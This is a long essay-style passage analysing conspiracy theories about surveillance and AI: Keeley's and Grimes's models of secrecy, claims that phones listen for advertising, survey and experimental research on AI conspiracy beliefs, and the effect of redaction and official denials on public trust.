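Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, looked for a way to tell bad conspiracy theories from good ones and concluded that no definition could do it, since Watergate had all the usual marks of a bad one. His list of theories in circulation included the claims that aliens mutilate cattle and that the NSA monitored and recorded all transatlantic communications. The Church Committee had already confirmed part of the NSA claim, for telegrams, 23 years earlier.

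Keeley's main example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. Some people believed that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms had known of the attack in advance, because of early reports of a warning and claims that none of its staff were in the building. Keeley calls such information "errant data", meaning that the official account contradicts it or fails to explain it. A conspiracy theory can explain the errant data along with everything the official account explains, which makes it look like the better theory. Keeley answers that even a perfectly true account would not fit all the data, because witnesses misremember and reporters make mistakes on the day of a bombing.

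Keeley doesn't think the trouble with conspiracy theories is that nothing could ever disprove them, though critics often make this complaint. Neutrinos are hard to detect, but they don't try to avoid detection, whereas Richard Nixon did his best to mislead the people investigating Watergate. If they had dropped the theory as soon as the evidence seemed to go against it, they might never have caught him.

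Keeley argues that the theory requires more distrust as it ages. At first it involves a few agents and their superiors. Then the FBI investigates and reports no such plot, so the believer has to add the FBI. Reporters look into it and publish nothing, so they must be in on it too. Each addition preserves the theory, but eventually the believer distrusts so many sources that little is left to base any belief on.

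Suppose an investigator is a quarter as likely to find nothing if the plot is real as if it isn't. If the odds that the plot is real start at 1:4, one report of finding nothing lowers them to 1:16, a second to 1:64 and a third to 1:256. A believer can avoid these reductions by supposing that all three investigators joined the plot, but that makes the theory more elaborate and so less probable to begin with.

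The phone-records programme is an awkward case for this argument. In 2012, a sceptic who said that a court, several congressional committees and the phone companies all knew about it would have sounded like one of Keeley's believers, but would have been right. The sceptic had a specific reason to expect those institutions to stay silent, because the law bound them to secrecy. Nor did he have to believe that the newspapers were keeping the secret too. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that an AT&T technician, Mark Klein, had alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, had also tried to raise the alarm. The press covered some of this, but little came of it until Snowden produced documents.

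Hagen uses these cases to answer the familiar objection that "someone would have talked". Sometimes people do talk and few listen. That should make people slower to dismiss a theory merely because officials have never confirmed it, but it doesn't support a theory for which no insider has come forward.

### How long a large secret lasts

Keeley never says how many silent people are too many. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to put a number on it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives this formula for a conspiracy with a constant number of members:

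L(t) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

In this model, N people know the secret, and each has probability p of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. One person keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − p, and all N keep quiet with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one exposes the secret with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a steady yearly rate of exposure, like the rate at which a radioactive atom decays. The probability that somebody inside the conspiracy has exposed it within t years is then L(t) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)), where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

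For the NSA's PRISM programme, Grimes set N at 30,000, the agency's whole staff, t at six years, and p at 0.00000409, or about four in a million. With these values, (1 − p)^N is 0.8845, so the yearly rate is 0.1155. Over six years that comes to 0.693, and L(6) = 1 − exp(−0.693), which is 0.50. Grimes had calculated p by assuming that PRISM had an even chance of exposure by the time Snowden exposed it, so this result confirms only his arithmetic.

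He then applied this p to popular theories. If all 411,000 people working for NASA at its 1965 peak had known that the Moon landings were fake, the chance of exposure would have passed 95% in under four years. To keep the chance of exposure below 5% for ten years, a conspiracy could have at most 1,257 members.

The formula underestimates the risk of exposure for very large plots, because its yearly rate, 1 − (1 − p)^N, can never exceed 1, however many people know. Under this formula, a secret shared by everyone on Earth would have a 37% chance of lasting a year. Multiplying N by p gives a more natural rate. This changes the PRISM figure only from 50% to 52%, but it shortens the time in which a Moon landing hoax would reach a 95% chance of exposure from 3.7 years to 1.8. Correcting the formula would therefore strengthen Grimes's conclusion.

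He has corrected a different error. In the original paper he also considered conspiracies whose members gradually die, and his curves for these showed the probability of exposure rising and then falling. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, objected that this was like dead patients coming back to life, since a conspiracy cannot become unexposed. Within weeks Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, accepted that the formula holds only when N is constant. When N changes, one has to add up the rate over time:

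L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds)

where N(s) is the number of members still alive at time s. His conclusions about the Moon landings and the other theories rested on a constant N, and they stand as far as this error is concerned. He used the corrected form in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

The more serious objection is to how Grimes estimated p. He used three cases that had all come to light: PRISM; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and a scandal over unsound forensic evidence at the FBI. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, points out that nobody can count the conspiracies that stayed secret, so nobody knows what share of all conspiracies fail. Grimes concedes that using only exposed cases may make p too high, but he thinks his other choices, especially counting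 every NSA employee as a conspirator, more than compensate.

That choice shows how loosely the data constrain p. If only 1,000 NSA employees knew about PRISM, the same method gives a p thirty times as high. The FBI case gives one sixty times as high. If an AI plot required 10,000 people to know its purpose for five years, the chance of exposure would be 18% with the PRISM value and 99% with the FBI value, so the formula cannot settle whether such a plot would be exposed.

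Hagen reports a further objection from Dentith that a conspiracy may need many workers but tell only a few of them what the work is for. That is fair, and it is how intelligence agencies operate. The plausibility of the sweeping claim therefore depends on how many people would have to understand the aim, not how many work on AI. The plotters can hide the aim from most workers only if the system would subdue the population without its own engineers noticing, which is another improbable assumption. The narrow claim doesn't need this assumption, since a few hundred cleared staff could run an undisclosed data collection program for years.

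### Do phones listen in order to target advertising?

Many people have talked about something, say a kayaking holiday, and soon afterwards seen an advertisement for kayaks. Some conclude that their phone was listening. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who helped test the idea, called it "probably a rational fear" in The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 9.15.18* (2018), because apps can use phones' microphones and companies collect a great deal of data from phones.

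Part of the suspicion is true. Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri listen for a wake phrase, and they sometimes mistake other sounds for it and start recording by accident. In 2019 journalists revealed that Amazon, Google and Apple had people listening to samples of recordings to check how accurately the software had interpreted them. The *Guardian* reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard private conversations, including talks between doctors and patients. Apple apologised and stopped keeping recordings by default.

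Siri users sued Apple that year. According to Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025), they alleged that contractors had reviewed accidental recordings and that Apple had shared data with advertisers to improve their targeting. Apple agreed to pay $95 million without admitting wrongdoing, and said it had never used Siri data for advertising. In *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal for people whose private conversations Apple had obtained or shared after an unintended activation. The order does not say that anyone used the recordings for advertising. Even Lowey, the plaintiffs' law firm, describes the listening and transcribing as an effort to improve Siri and Apple's dictation service in *Apple Agrees to Settle Siri User Privacy Claims For $95 Million* (2025). Companies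 often settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so the payment is only weak evidence for the advertising claim.

From 2023 Cox Media Group, an American media and marketing firm, sold small businesses a service called "Active Listening". It said that AI could pick out likely customers from conversations near their phones, televisions and smart speakers. *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation* (2026), by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, quotes the company's website: "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely." Staff asked clients, "Where do you want us to listen?" In 2024 a sales presentation for the service leaked to the press, and people who had suspected for years that their phones were listening could now quote a marketing company that claimed to do it.

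According to the FTC's complaint, the service used no voice data. Cox was buying lists of email addresses from data brokers and reselling them at a large markup. Cox had promised that the lists would be local, but only a fraction of the people on them lived near the business that was paying. In May 2026 the FTC announced that Cox and two smaller firms would pay $930,000 to settle the charges. Willison (2026), in *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay*, repeats his 2024 guess that someone invented a fancy name for ordinary ad targeting and the sales team then got carried away.

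A confession is usually strong evidence, because people seldom admit to things they haven't done. But this firm had a product to sell and would have made the same boast whether or not the technology worked, so the boast was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The FTC's findings are limited too, since they concern one product and cannot rule out that another company is listening.

*Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018) is the best direct test of the wider claim. The team, mostly at Northeastern University, collected 17,260 Android apps and found that 44% of them asked for permission to use the microphone. They chose 9,100 that seemed capable of leaking sound or pictures and ran them on ten real phones. A program tapped and swiped at random in each app for up to 16 minutes while the researchers recorded everything the app sent over the internet, decrypting it where they could. They then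 searched this traffic for audio, image and video files.

The researchers found no app sending out audio, but they did find apps spying on users in other ways. Some uploaded users' photos without clearly telling them, and GoPuff, a food-delivery app, sent an analytics company video of the user's screen, including the postcode the user had typed in. Android required no permission for recording the screen in this way.

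The test could have missed some kinds of listening. The researchers did not look at what apps do in the background, and their method would not catch an app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only the text. They knew of two voice assistants that did this. The test also tapped at random, so it could not log in to accounts. Suppose one in a thousand of these apps was secretly uploading sound. A perfect test of 9,100 apps would find none of them about once in 9,000 tries. If the test could catch only a quarter of such apps, it would find none about one time in ten. The result is strong evidence against widespread uploading of recordings by Android apps while they are in use, but weaker evidence against subtler methods or anything newer phones do.

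The kayak advertisement has simpler explanations than a microphone. The person may have searched for kayaks or bought a tent, or a friend may have looked up the holiday after the conversation. Other matches happen by chance. Someone who sees 100 advertisements a day sees 36,500 a year, and if one in 10,000 happens to match a recent conversation, that person will see three or four uncanny matches a year and remember them but not the other advertisements.

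The versions of the belief below start from what the record supports and go steadily further.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Voice assistants sometimes record people by accident, and reviewers have listened to some of the recordings. | Press reports in 2019, after which Apple apologised. |
| Apple used accidental recordings to target advertising. | Siri users alleged it. Apple denied it and settled, and no court decided the point. |
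| Ordinary apps constantly record conversations for advertisers. | Cox advertised such a service, but the FTC says it used no voice data. Pan and colleagues found no app sending audio. |
| Companies and governments record everyone through their phones in order to control them. | Nothing in these cases supports it. |

First, the claim grows in scope from "Siri sometimes records by accident" to "phones record all the time", and a fault in one company's assistant becomes the practice of a whole industry. People can miss this change because "my phone listens to me" is a fair description of both. A device that waits for its wake phrase is listening in a sense, as Cox pointed out on its website.

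The alleged motive changes as well. Apple's reviewers listened to recordings to improve the software. In the next versions of the story the motive is advertising money, and in the last it is control of the population. Each change needs its own evidence, which the recordings cannot provide because the same recording could serve any of these purposes.

Finally, belief becomes more resistant to disproof. A believer who hears about the Northeastern test may answer that the apps stop recording when researchers are watching. This is conceivable, since Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced the pollution in the exhaust while it lasted. But if listening apps would stop recording during any test, finding no recording is equally likely whether or not the apps normally listen, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The believer can reasonably leave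 the odds unchanged, but not raise them. Some believers do raise them, and take the FTC's case against Cox as proof of a cover-up. That would make sense only if the FTC were more likely to call the service a fake if it were real than if it were a fake.

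## What leads people to believe conspiracy theories about AI

Psychologists have measured belief in conspiracy theories since at least the 1990s but have only recently asked about AI. Their findings concern both traits of the believer, such as a general readiness to suspect plots, and traits of the AI, such as how independently it seems to act. Nearly all of this evidence comes from questionnaires, some of which count agreement with documented facts about surveillance as a sign of conspiracy belief.

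### A general readiness to suspect plots

In *Attitudes Towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) tested whether people with a strong conspiracy mentality think worse of AI. They recruited 298 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The participants filled in several personality questionnaires and rated twelve statements about AI, such as "I am afraid of AI" and "AI will make this world a better place". The researchers measured conspiracy mentality with the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire, a set of five statements that Bruder and colleagues had published just before the Snowden disclosures.

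Stein and colleagues found that people with a stronger conspiracy mentality had more negative attitudes to AI, with a correlation of −0.22. Conspiracy mentality explained a further 4% of the differences in attitude after accounting for age, gender and eight other personality traits. Of those eight traits, only agreeableness predicted attitudes, and agreeable people liked AI more. The researchers think trust explains both results, since most people cannot judge an AI system for themselves and have to rely on the intentions of whoever built it.

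The study shows that suspicious people tend to view AI slightly more negatively, but a negative attitude is not a conspiracy belief, and the study does not show what these people suspect.

### Independence, and whose interests the AI serves

Zhao and colleagues made what they describe as the first attempt to find out what predicts conspiracy beliefs about AI. They began by surveying 300 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Participants rated their agreement with ten conspiracy statements about AI, five with human culprits and five with AI itself as the culprit, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The average rating was 3.17, below the midpoint of 4.

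The survey also asked how people saw AI in general.

| Perception of AI | What a sample question asked | Correlation with AI conspiracy belief |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether AI could operate without human help | 0.32 |
| Shared interests | Whether the interests of AI and humans match | −0.19 |
| Intelligence | Whether AI solves problems better or worse than humans | 0.09 |
| Transparency | Whether lay people can easily understand AI's decisions | 0.00 |

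The figures for intelligence and transparency are too small to distinguish from zero. People who thought AI could act alone were more likely to suspect a plot, but people who thought it was very clever were not. The sample question on transparency is about how easy AI's decisions are to follow, so that result doesn't cover how open companies are about their use of AI.

A survey like this cannot separate cause from effect. Someone who already believes that AI is secretly running things will naturally describe it as independent. So Zhao and colleagues ran three experiments in which they randomly assigned what each participant read about an invented product.

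In the first study, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, an AI that recommends products in a shopping app. Half read that it needed instructions from users and half that it did not. The researchers also told half that ShopWise aimed to maximise users' interests and half that it aimed to maximise developers' interests, so there were four versions. Participants imagined using the app, described the experience, and then rated five conspiracy statements about it. One was that governments or corporations used ShopWise to collect personal information "in order to control society".

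The second experiment, with another 400 Americans, replaced the shopping app with ChatBanker, a banking assistant. The assistant either needed information from users to personalise its answers or could do so without it, and it served either the bank or its customers. The third experiment used ShopWise again, with 400 Americans and 397 people in China. The table gives the average conspiracy belief in each condition, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

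| Experiment | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Serves the company | Serves the users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, US | 2.83 | 3.74 | 3.61 | 2.97 |
| Banking app, US | 2.59 | 3.13 | 3.10 | 2.60 |
| Shopping app, US and China | 2.73 | 3.43 | 3.45 | 2.70 |

Both effects appeared every time. They range from about a third to six-tenths of a standard deviation, which is large for a short description of a fictional app. The descriptions made people disagree less with the conspiracy statements, but every average in the table is below 4, so the typical participant still did not accept them.

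The first experiment's results may have been inflated because its two descriptions were not fully separate. People who read that ShopWise served its users also rated it as less autonomous. This did not happen with the banking app, where both effects were smaller. But the banking description also changed people's ratings of the AI's autonomy less, so we can't tell from this comparison how large the effect of autonomy would be in a cleaner test.

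A harder problem is that participants may have been reacting to an app that seemed to be watching them, rather than to its autonomy itself. A banking assistant that gives personal advice without asking for personal information must already have that information from somewhere, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions of autonomy involved possible invasions of privacy. An autonomous machine that handles no personal data, such as a parcel-sorting robot, might produce a much smaller effect, but none of the experiments tested one.

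VU Amsterdam's *A sense of threat fuels belief in conspiracy theories* (2026), a press summary of Zhao's research, refers to AI that seems to pursue "its own interests", but the experiments compared an app that served its users with one that served a developer or a bank. Many people reasonably assume that any free app has this ordinary conflict of interest. Learning of it still made participants more inclined to believe that the app was helping somebody control society.

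### Americans and Chinese

The American participants in the third experiment believed the conspiracy statements more than the Chinese participants did. Zhao and colleagues had expected autonomy to matter more in the United States, because earlier research had found Americans more worried about AI and privacy. They found no significant difference in the effect of autonomy, but the effect of shared interests did differ. Whether ShopWise was described as serving its users or its developers explained about 14% of the variation in conspiracy belief among the Chinese participants but only about 1% among the Americans. The description also changed Chinese participants' views of whose interests the app served far more than it changed Americans' views, so the Americans may have doubted a company's assurance that its app served their interests.

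An exploratory analysis suggested that the Chinese participants believed less because they worried less about privacy. That may be right, but they were also younger than the Americans, and about 92% of them had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 57% of the Americans. People in China may also hesitate to agree in an online survey that a government uses an app to control society. Americans could also draw on the Church Committee, Snowden's disclosures and years of reporting on surveillance. Participants were not asked what they knew about surveillance, so the experiment cannot show how much any of this mattered.

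### The role of threat

Zhao and colleagues propose that AI that is autonomous or serves someone else makes people feel that society is under threat, and that this feeling leads them to look for culprits. To test this, they asked participants how much AI made them worry that something bad would happen to society. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The estimate multiplies the strengths of two links, one from the description of the AI to the feeling of threat and one from that feeling to conspiracy belief.

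The results were inconsistent. For the shopping app, threat accounted for part of the effect of autonomy, but its role in the effect of shared interests was not statistically significant. For the banking app, the pattern was reversed. In the study of Americans and Chinese, threat accounted for part of both effects. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference between shopping and banking may explain the inconsistency, but they call the idea speculative.

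They then pooled all their data and found that both characteristics had a significant indirect effect on conspiracy belief through threat. In the published results, however, autonomy lowers the feeling of threat (a link of −0.211) and shared interests raise it (0.150), the opposite of what each separate study found. The figures for the two characteristics were probably swapped. If so, autonomy's link to threat is 0.150. Multiplying that by threat's link to conspiracy belief (0.562) gives 0.084, the part of autonomy's effect that passes through threat. Threat would then account for roughly a third of autonomy's effect and somewhat more than half of the effect of shared interests.

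Even with the labels corrected, this doesn't prove that threat causes the belief. The experimenters controlled what people read, but not how threatened they felt, and a person who has decided that an app helps to control society will feel threatened as a result. Better evidence that threat causes conspiracy beliefs comes from research on natural disasters. In the doctoral thesis *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories and Societal Challenges* (2026), Zhao varied the disaster risk that participants read about. A higher risk increased their conspiracy beliefs, most strongly when they also read that the capacity to cope was low. None of these studies ran the equivalent experiment for AI, which would change the danger while keeping the product the same.

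Participants in the survey reported much less threat to themselves (1.89 on average) than to society (2.82). When the analysis included both, only threat to society reliably linked their view of AI to conspiracy belief. The worry seems to be more about society than about themselves.

### Human culprits and AI culprits

In the survey of 300 Americans, scores on statements that officials misuse AI to control people had a correlation of 0.78 with scores on statements that AI itself is trying to control people. Zhao and colleagues concluded that both kinds of statement measured much the same thing and combined them into one score. Yet the two claims seem very different, because the first extends a known pattern of agencies misusing technology and nothing comparable supports the second.

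A factor analysis, which checks whether a single underlying tendency could produce the whole pattern of answers, only partly supported this conclusion. The one-tendency model passed two of three tests of fit, but its error on the third was 0.135, and researchers commonly require less than 0.08. This suggests that one tendency describes the answers fairly well but not completely.

The answers might be correlated for several reasons. A person who distrusts whoever controls AI may be as willing to believe claims about officials as claims about machines. Both kinds of statement also include allegations about monitoring. Finally, people who reject both kinds contribute to the correlation as much as people who believe both, and since the average was 3.17, much of the 0.78 may come from people who rejected everything.

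The correlation also doesn't mean that people found the two kinds of plot equally believable. It would be exactly the same if every respondent had rated the statements about humans two points higher than the statements about AI. The combined score doesn't show such differences either. Someone who gives 5 to all five statements about human culprits and 1 to all five about AI scores 3.0 overall, the same as someone who gives 3 to everything. Yet the first person has a definite view about governments and companies and dismisses the idea of scheming machines, while the second mildly doubts all of it.

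Conspiracy theories about officials abusing AI might also lead people to believe that AI itself is conspiring. In four further experiments for the thesis, with 2,201 participants, Zhao had people read AI conspiracy theories, some of them about social media, predictive policing or health, and then measured how far they attributed human qualities to AI. The first experiment found no significant effect, but in the later ones people who had read the theories saw AI as more human. In the last, the effect remained after participants interacted with an AI, and those who had read the theories used more personal pronouns during the interaction. Zhao and colleagues had earlier suggested that people who see AI as human-like may be more likely to believe it is conspiring, but the experiments did not test this.

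### The Turkish scale

Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Future*, developed a longer questionnaire, the Artificial Intelligence Conspiracy Beliefs Scale. They drew on theories circulating on social networks and on research into people's concerns about AI, wrote 49 statements, and reduced them to 30 after consulting experts and analysing the answers of 788 people in Turkey. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The 30 statements form five groups:

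- global control (8 statements)
- disinformation (5)
- human labour and human intelligence (7)
- the arms race and world peace (5)
- personal relationships and social influence (5)

One statement, revised on the experts' advice, is recognisably a conspiracy theory: it describes a world order controlled by AI, with "only a handful of humans" holding the power behind it. Another, from the original list, reads "AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans". This is a pessimistic prediction that mentions no plot or secrecy. Some AI researchers who worry about losing control of future systems would agree with it.

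The correlations suggest that the scale measures ordinary fear as well as conspiracy belief. Scores correlated at 0.51 with a questionnaire on general conspiracy beliefs, which includes a statement that somebody is hiding evidence of alien contact. They correlated more strongly, at 0.56 to 0.65, with three measures of anxiety about AI, most of all with anxiety about losing jobs to it. This is not surprising, since Lin and colleagues based their statements partly on research into people's worries. A high scorer may therefore be frightened of AI without believing that anyone is hiding anything.

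The Turkish respondents also agreed with the statements far more than Zhao's participants did. Women averaged 3.73 and men 3.56, both above the midpoint of 3. Statements about global control had the lowest averages (3.54 for women and 3.30 for men), while several other groups of statements averaged close to 4. The respondents may have been unusually conspiratorial, and they may not have seen much of what they agreed with as a conspiracy theory. Bruder and colleagues' earlier findings support the first explanation, since conspiracy mentality was higher in Turkey (7.3 out of 10) than in the United States (6.3) or Germany (5.9). Lin and colleagues found their respondents through internet forums, Facebook and WhatsApp, and more than half were university students, so the averages are weak evidence about Turkey as a whole.

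### Suspicion or knowledge?

One of Zhao's statements is that governments and corporations use AI "to constantly monitor individuals, infringing on their privacy rights". Much of this monitoring is on the public record, including ICE's face-recognition app and the number-plate cameras that police search. The monitoring can be more or less constant, and it is up to the courts to decide whether it infringes anyone's rights. The statement does not mention secrecy, so a civil liberties lawyer could give it a 7 for professional reasons without believing in a hidden plot.

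The Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire has the same problem because it includes the statement that government agencies closely monitor all citizens. In *An examination of the factorial and convergent validity of four measures*, Swami and colleagues (2017) gave this and three other questionnaires to 803 American adults in May 2016. They call the monitoring statement "almost certainly factual" and think two more of the questionnaire's five statements, about unreported events and politicians' hidden motives, could also be read as factual. They advise researchers to stop using the questionnaire.

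Researchers still use the questionnaire. *Contemporary trends in psychological research on conspiracy beliefs*, a systematic review, counts 57 studies that used it, the second-highest total for any questionnaire. *Shared and vaccine-specific factors associated with COVID-19 and influenza vaccination intentions*, a Polish study, still counts the belief that citizens are monitored towards a person's conspiracy mentality. Stein and colleagues also used the questionnaire, although they describe conspiracy theories as explanations that defy common sense or "publicly presented facts". Someone who had learned about bulk collection from an official report would not be defying either by agreeing that citizens are monitored.

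Suppose a woman rated the monitoring statement 4 in early 2013, read Snowden's files that summer, and then rated it 9. Her overall score, the average of her ratings for the five statements, would rise by a full point without any change in her temperament. That is half a standard deviation in Bruder's American sample, and as large as the gap between the American and Turkish averages. The monitoring statement could also affect the link that Stein and colleagues found, because a person who knows about mass surveillance has a good reason to be wary of a technology that makes it cheaper.

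General questionnaires are supposed to avoid this. *The common factor of conspiracy mentality* explains that they are appealing because they are less "content-contaminated" than questions about particular theories. Questions about particular theories can be just as awkward. Swami and colleagues tested one stating that government agencies such as the CIA and FBI organised the assassination of Martin Luther King. The Church Committee's files prove that the FBI ran a secret campaign against King, though they do not prove the accusation. A person who has read them therefore has more reason than most to take it seriously.

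The scores by education in the Turkish study also fit the idea that the scales partly measure knowledge. Less educated people are usually more likely to believe conspiracy theories, and earlier research reviewed by Stein and colleagues found that they worry more about AI. But in the Turkish study, scores rose with education, from an average of 3.51 for people with only a high-school education to 3.63 for undergraduates and 3.75 for graduates. The gap between the high-school group and graduates was widest, at 0.31 points, for disinformation and for personal relationships. People do use AI to produce fake pictures and articles, and graduates may have read more about this. For global control, the group of statements closest to a classic conspiracy theory, the gap was 0.22 points and not statistically significant.

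This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The gaps are too similar in size to show that education matters more for some subjects than for others. Only 92 people had no more than a high-school education, and those who answer a survey about AI on social media may not be typical of that group. The comparison did not adjust for age. In a five-statement version of the same scale, the differences by education were not significant.

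There is also good evidence that these questionnaires measure suspicion. If people had come to agree with the monitoring statement because they knew the news, their answers to it should have become less closely related to their answers to the other four after 2013. In the 2016 data, however, Swami and colleagues found that answers to it still followed the tendency common to all five statements. Its loading was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the other four ranged from 0.70 to 0.85. A single tendency fit poorly in a stricter test on the other half of their sample, but the monitoring statement still does not stand out from the others.

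Knowledge of surveillance also cannot explain why conspiracy mentality correlates with paranoid thinking (0.45) and belief in the paranormal (0.46), as Bruder and colleagues found among British students. It also cannot explain why people accept stories that researchers have made up. Bruder and colleagues mention a study in which people who believed in a conspiracy to kill John F. Kennedy were more likely to accept an invented one behind the success of the energy drink Red Bull. *Fictitious Conspiracy, Paranormal, and Pseudoscience Beliefs Are Closely Related To Their Regular Counterparts* reports the same tendency in Turkey and the United Kingdom, for claims that participants could not have encountered before.

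So the scales probably do detect suspicion, mixed with an unknown amount of knowledge. The mixture is harmless in Zhao's experiments, which assigned descriptions at random and so should have spread well-informed people evenly across the groups. It matters much more when researchers compare countries or levels of education, or when somebody uses a score to judge an individual. Lin and colleagues suggest that government personnel could use their scale to identify people's conspiratorial tendencies and design programmes to stop such theories spreading. A government that did so would risk treating informed critics of its surveillance as conspiracy theorists.

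### Studies that could tell them apart

The simplest way to separate knowledge from suspicion is to ask people about real and invented surveillance programmes together. A test might describe ten documented programmes and ten invented ones in the same style. Suppose Anna accepts nine of the real ones and one fake, while Ben accepts nine of the real ones and eight fakes. They would get the same score on a questionnaire that contained only the real programmes. Including the fakes shows that Anna is well informed and that Ben believes nearly anything of the kind.

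Researchers could then check whether knowledge or readiness to believe fakes better predicts agreement with each statement on an AI conspiracy scale. If the scales measure suspicion, people like Ben should score high throughout. If they partly measure knowledge, people like Anna should score high on statements about government monitoring and low on statements about AI's plans for humanity. An invented secret programme might turn out to exist, so each fake should include a detail that researchers can confirm is false, such as a contract with a company that was never founded.

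Such a test would still not show how a disclosure affects people. None of the studies described here used a real one. Zhao's earlier experiments used fictional apps, and the later ones used conspiracy theories. An experiment could have half the participants read the Church Committee's account of the telegrams that the NSA collected for decades, which fewer people have heard of than Snowden's files. The other half would read about a government programme that was public from the start. Everyone would then rate three claims: that the agency has other undisclosed collections, that governments and companies are building AI to subdue the population, and that officials are hiding evidence of alien contact.

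People who treat the disclosure as evidence should become noticeably more confident of the first claim, slightly more confident of the second and no more confident of the third. If belief in all three rises together, the disclosure has made people more suspicious in general. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, the experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group, about twice as many as Zhao and colleagues had on each side of their comparisons in the American experiments.

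A real disclosure would be an even better test, but researchers can't plan for one. They would need to be already surveying the same people regularly, as Bale (2026) did in *Investigating the Stability of Conspiracy Mentality versus Specific Conspiracy Belief*, when it happened. Scores on the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire are steady enough for this, since Bruder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between answers given two weeks apart. If ratings of the monitoring statement rose sharply after a leak but ratings of the statement about secret organisations did not change, people would have been learning from the news. If both rose sharply, the leak would have changed how people saw the world more generally.

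## How secrecy, redaction and denial affect trust

At a public Senate hearing on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and when Wyden pressed him, he added, "Not wittingly." Less than three months later, the *Guardian* published a secret court order that required Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records every day.

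Clapper then gave two explanations that are hard to reconcile. In a television interview that June, he said he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could, which implies that he knew about the phone records when he answered. Later that month he apologised to the Senate Intelligence Committee for a "clearly erroneous" answer, saying that he had been thinking about the content of messages and that the phone records had not occurred to him. People judging his later denials had to consider whether he had lied or forgotten.

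After the leak, people who had watched the oversight hearing had reason to distrust the committee's silence as well as Clapper's word. Wyden had sent him the question a day in advance and knew that the answer was false, but secrecy rules stopped Wyden and his colleagues from correcting it in public.

Clapper could have declined to answer in public, but a refusal gives the secret away if officials refuse only when the true answer is yes. American agencies try to avoid this with the "Glomar response", in which they neither confirm nor deny that something exists. This reveals nothing if an agency gives the same answer about real and imaginary programmes. A routine denial hides the secret just as well, but a leak can expose it as false. By March 2013, a refusal from Clapper would have sounded like a yes, because the NSA's director had said publicly the previous summer that the agency did not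 keep files on millions of Americans.

Clapper came to think that the secrecy had been a mistake. He told The Daily Beast in February 2014 that the government should have told the public it was collecting phone records soon after the attacks of September 2001, and that people would probably have accepted the programme. Nobody can test that claim, but it points to two reasons for the anger after the leak. Some people objected to the collection itself, while others might have tolerated it but objected to learning about it from Snowden.

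### Blacked-out documents

Governments often answer a conspiracy theory by releasing documents with the sensitive parts blacked out. *Classified or Coverup?*, a 2016 paper by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his colleagues, tested how such redactions affect readers, using a well-known theory about TWA Flight 800. The airliner exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Federal investigators concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault, but the theory holds that a missile hit the plane and the government covered it up.

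In two preregistered experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to see documents supporting the official explanation, the same documents with passages apparently blacked out, or no such documents. The unredacted documents lowered belief in the conspiracy theory in both experiments, while the redacted ones lowered it less or not at all. The effect of the redactions was no stronger among people already prone to conspiracy theories.

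The redactions weakened a correction, but people who saw the redacted version were no more conspiratorial than those who had seen no correction. An agency that released a redacted document instead of nothing would therefore not clearly have done harm.

This reaction is not obviously irrational. Suppose a reader puts the odds of a cover-up at 1:4, or 20%. She thinks an honest agency would have a 90% chance of being able to produce a convincing document, and a dishonest one only a 30% chance. Seeing such a document lowers her odds to 1:12, or about 8%. But redaction makes the task easier for a dishonest agency, because it can hide whatever contradicts the rest of the document. If she thinks this raises the dishonest agency's chance to 60%, her odds fall only to 1:6, or about 14%. These numbers are invented, but they show how redaction can weaken a correction without being evidence of guilt.

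The experiments do not show how long the effect lasts or whether it would be the same for a current controversy. The crash was nearly two decades old, and most participants probably had little at stake in it.

### The jobs figures

A month before the 2012 presidential election, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that US unemployment had fallen to 7.8%. Jack Welch, a former head of General Electric, suggested that President Obama's team had manipulated the figure. In *How exposure to conspiracy theories can reduce trust in government*, Einstein and Glick (2015) gave some participants a newspaper-style article that combined the good economic news with Welch's claim and a calm rebuttal from a credible source. They then compared these participants' trust in government with that of people who had not read the claim.

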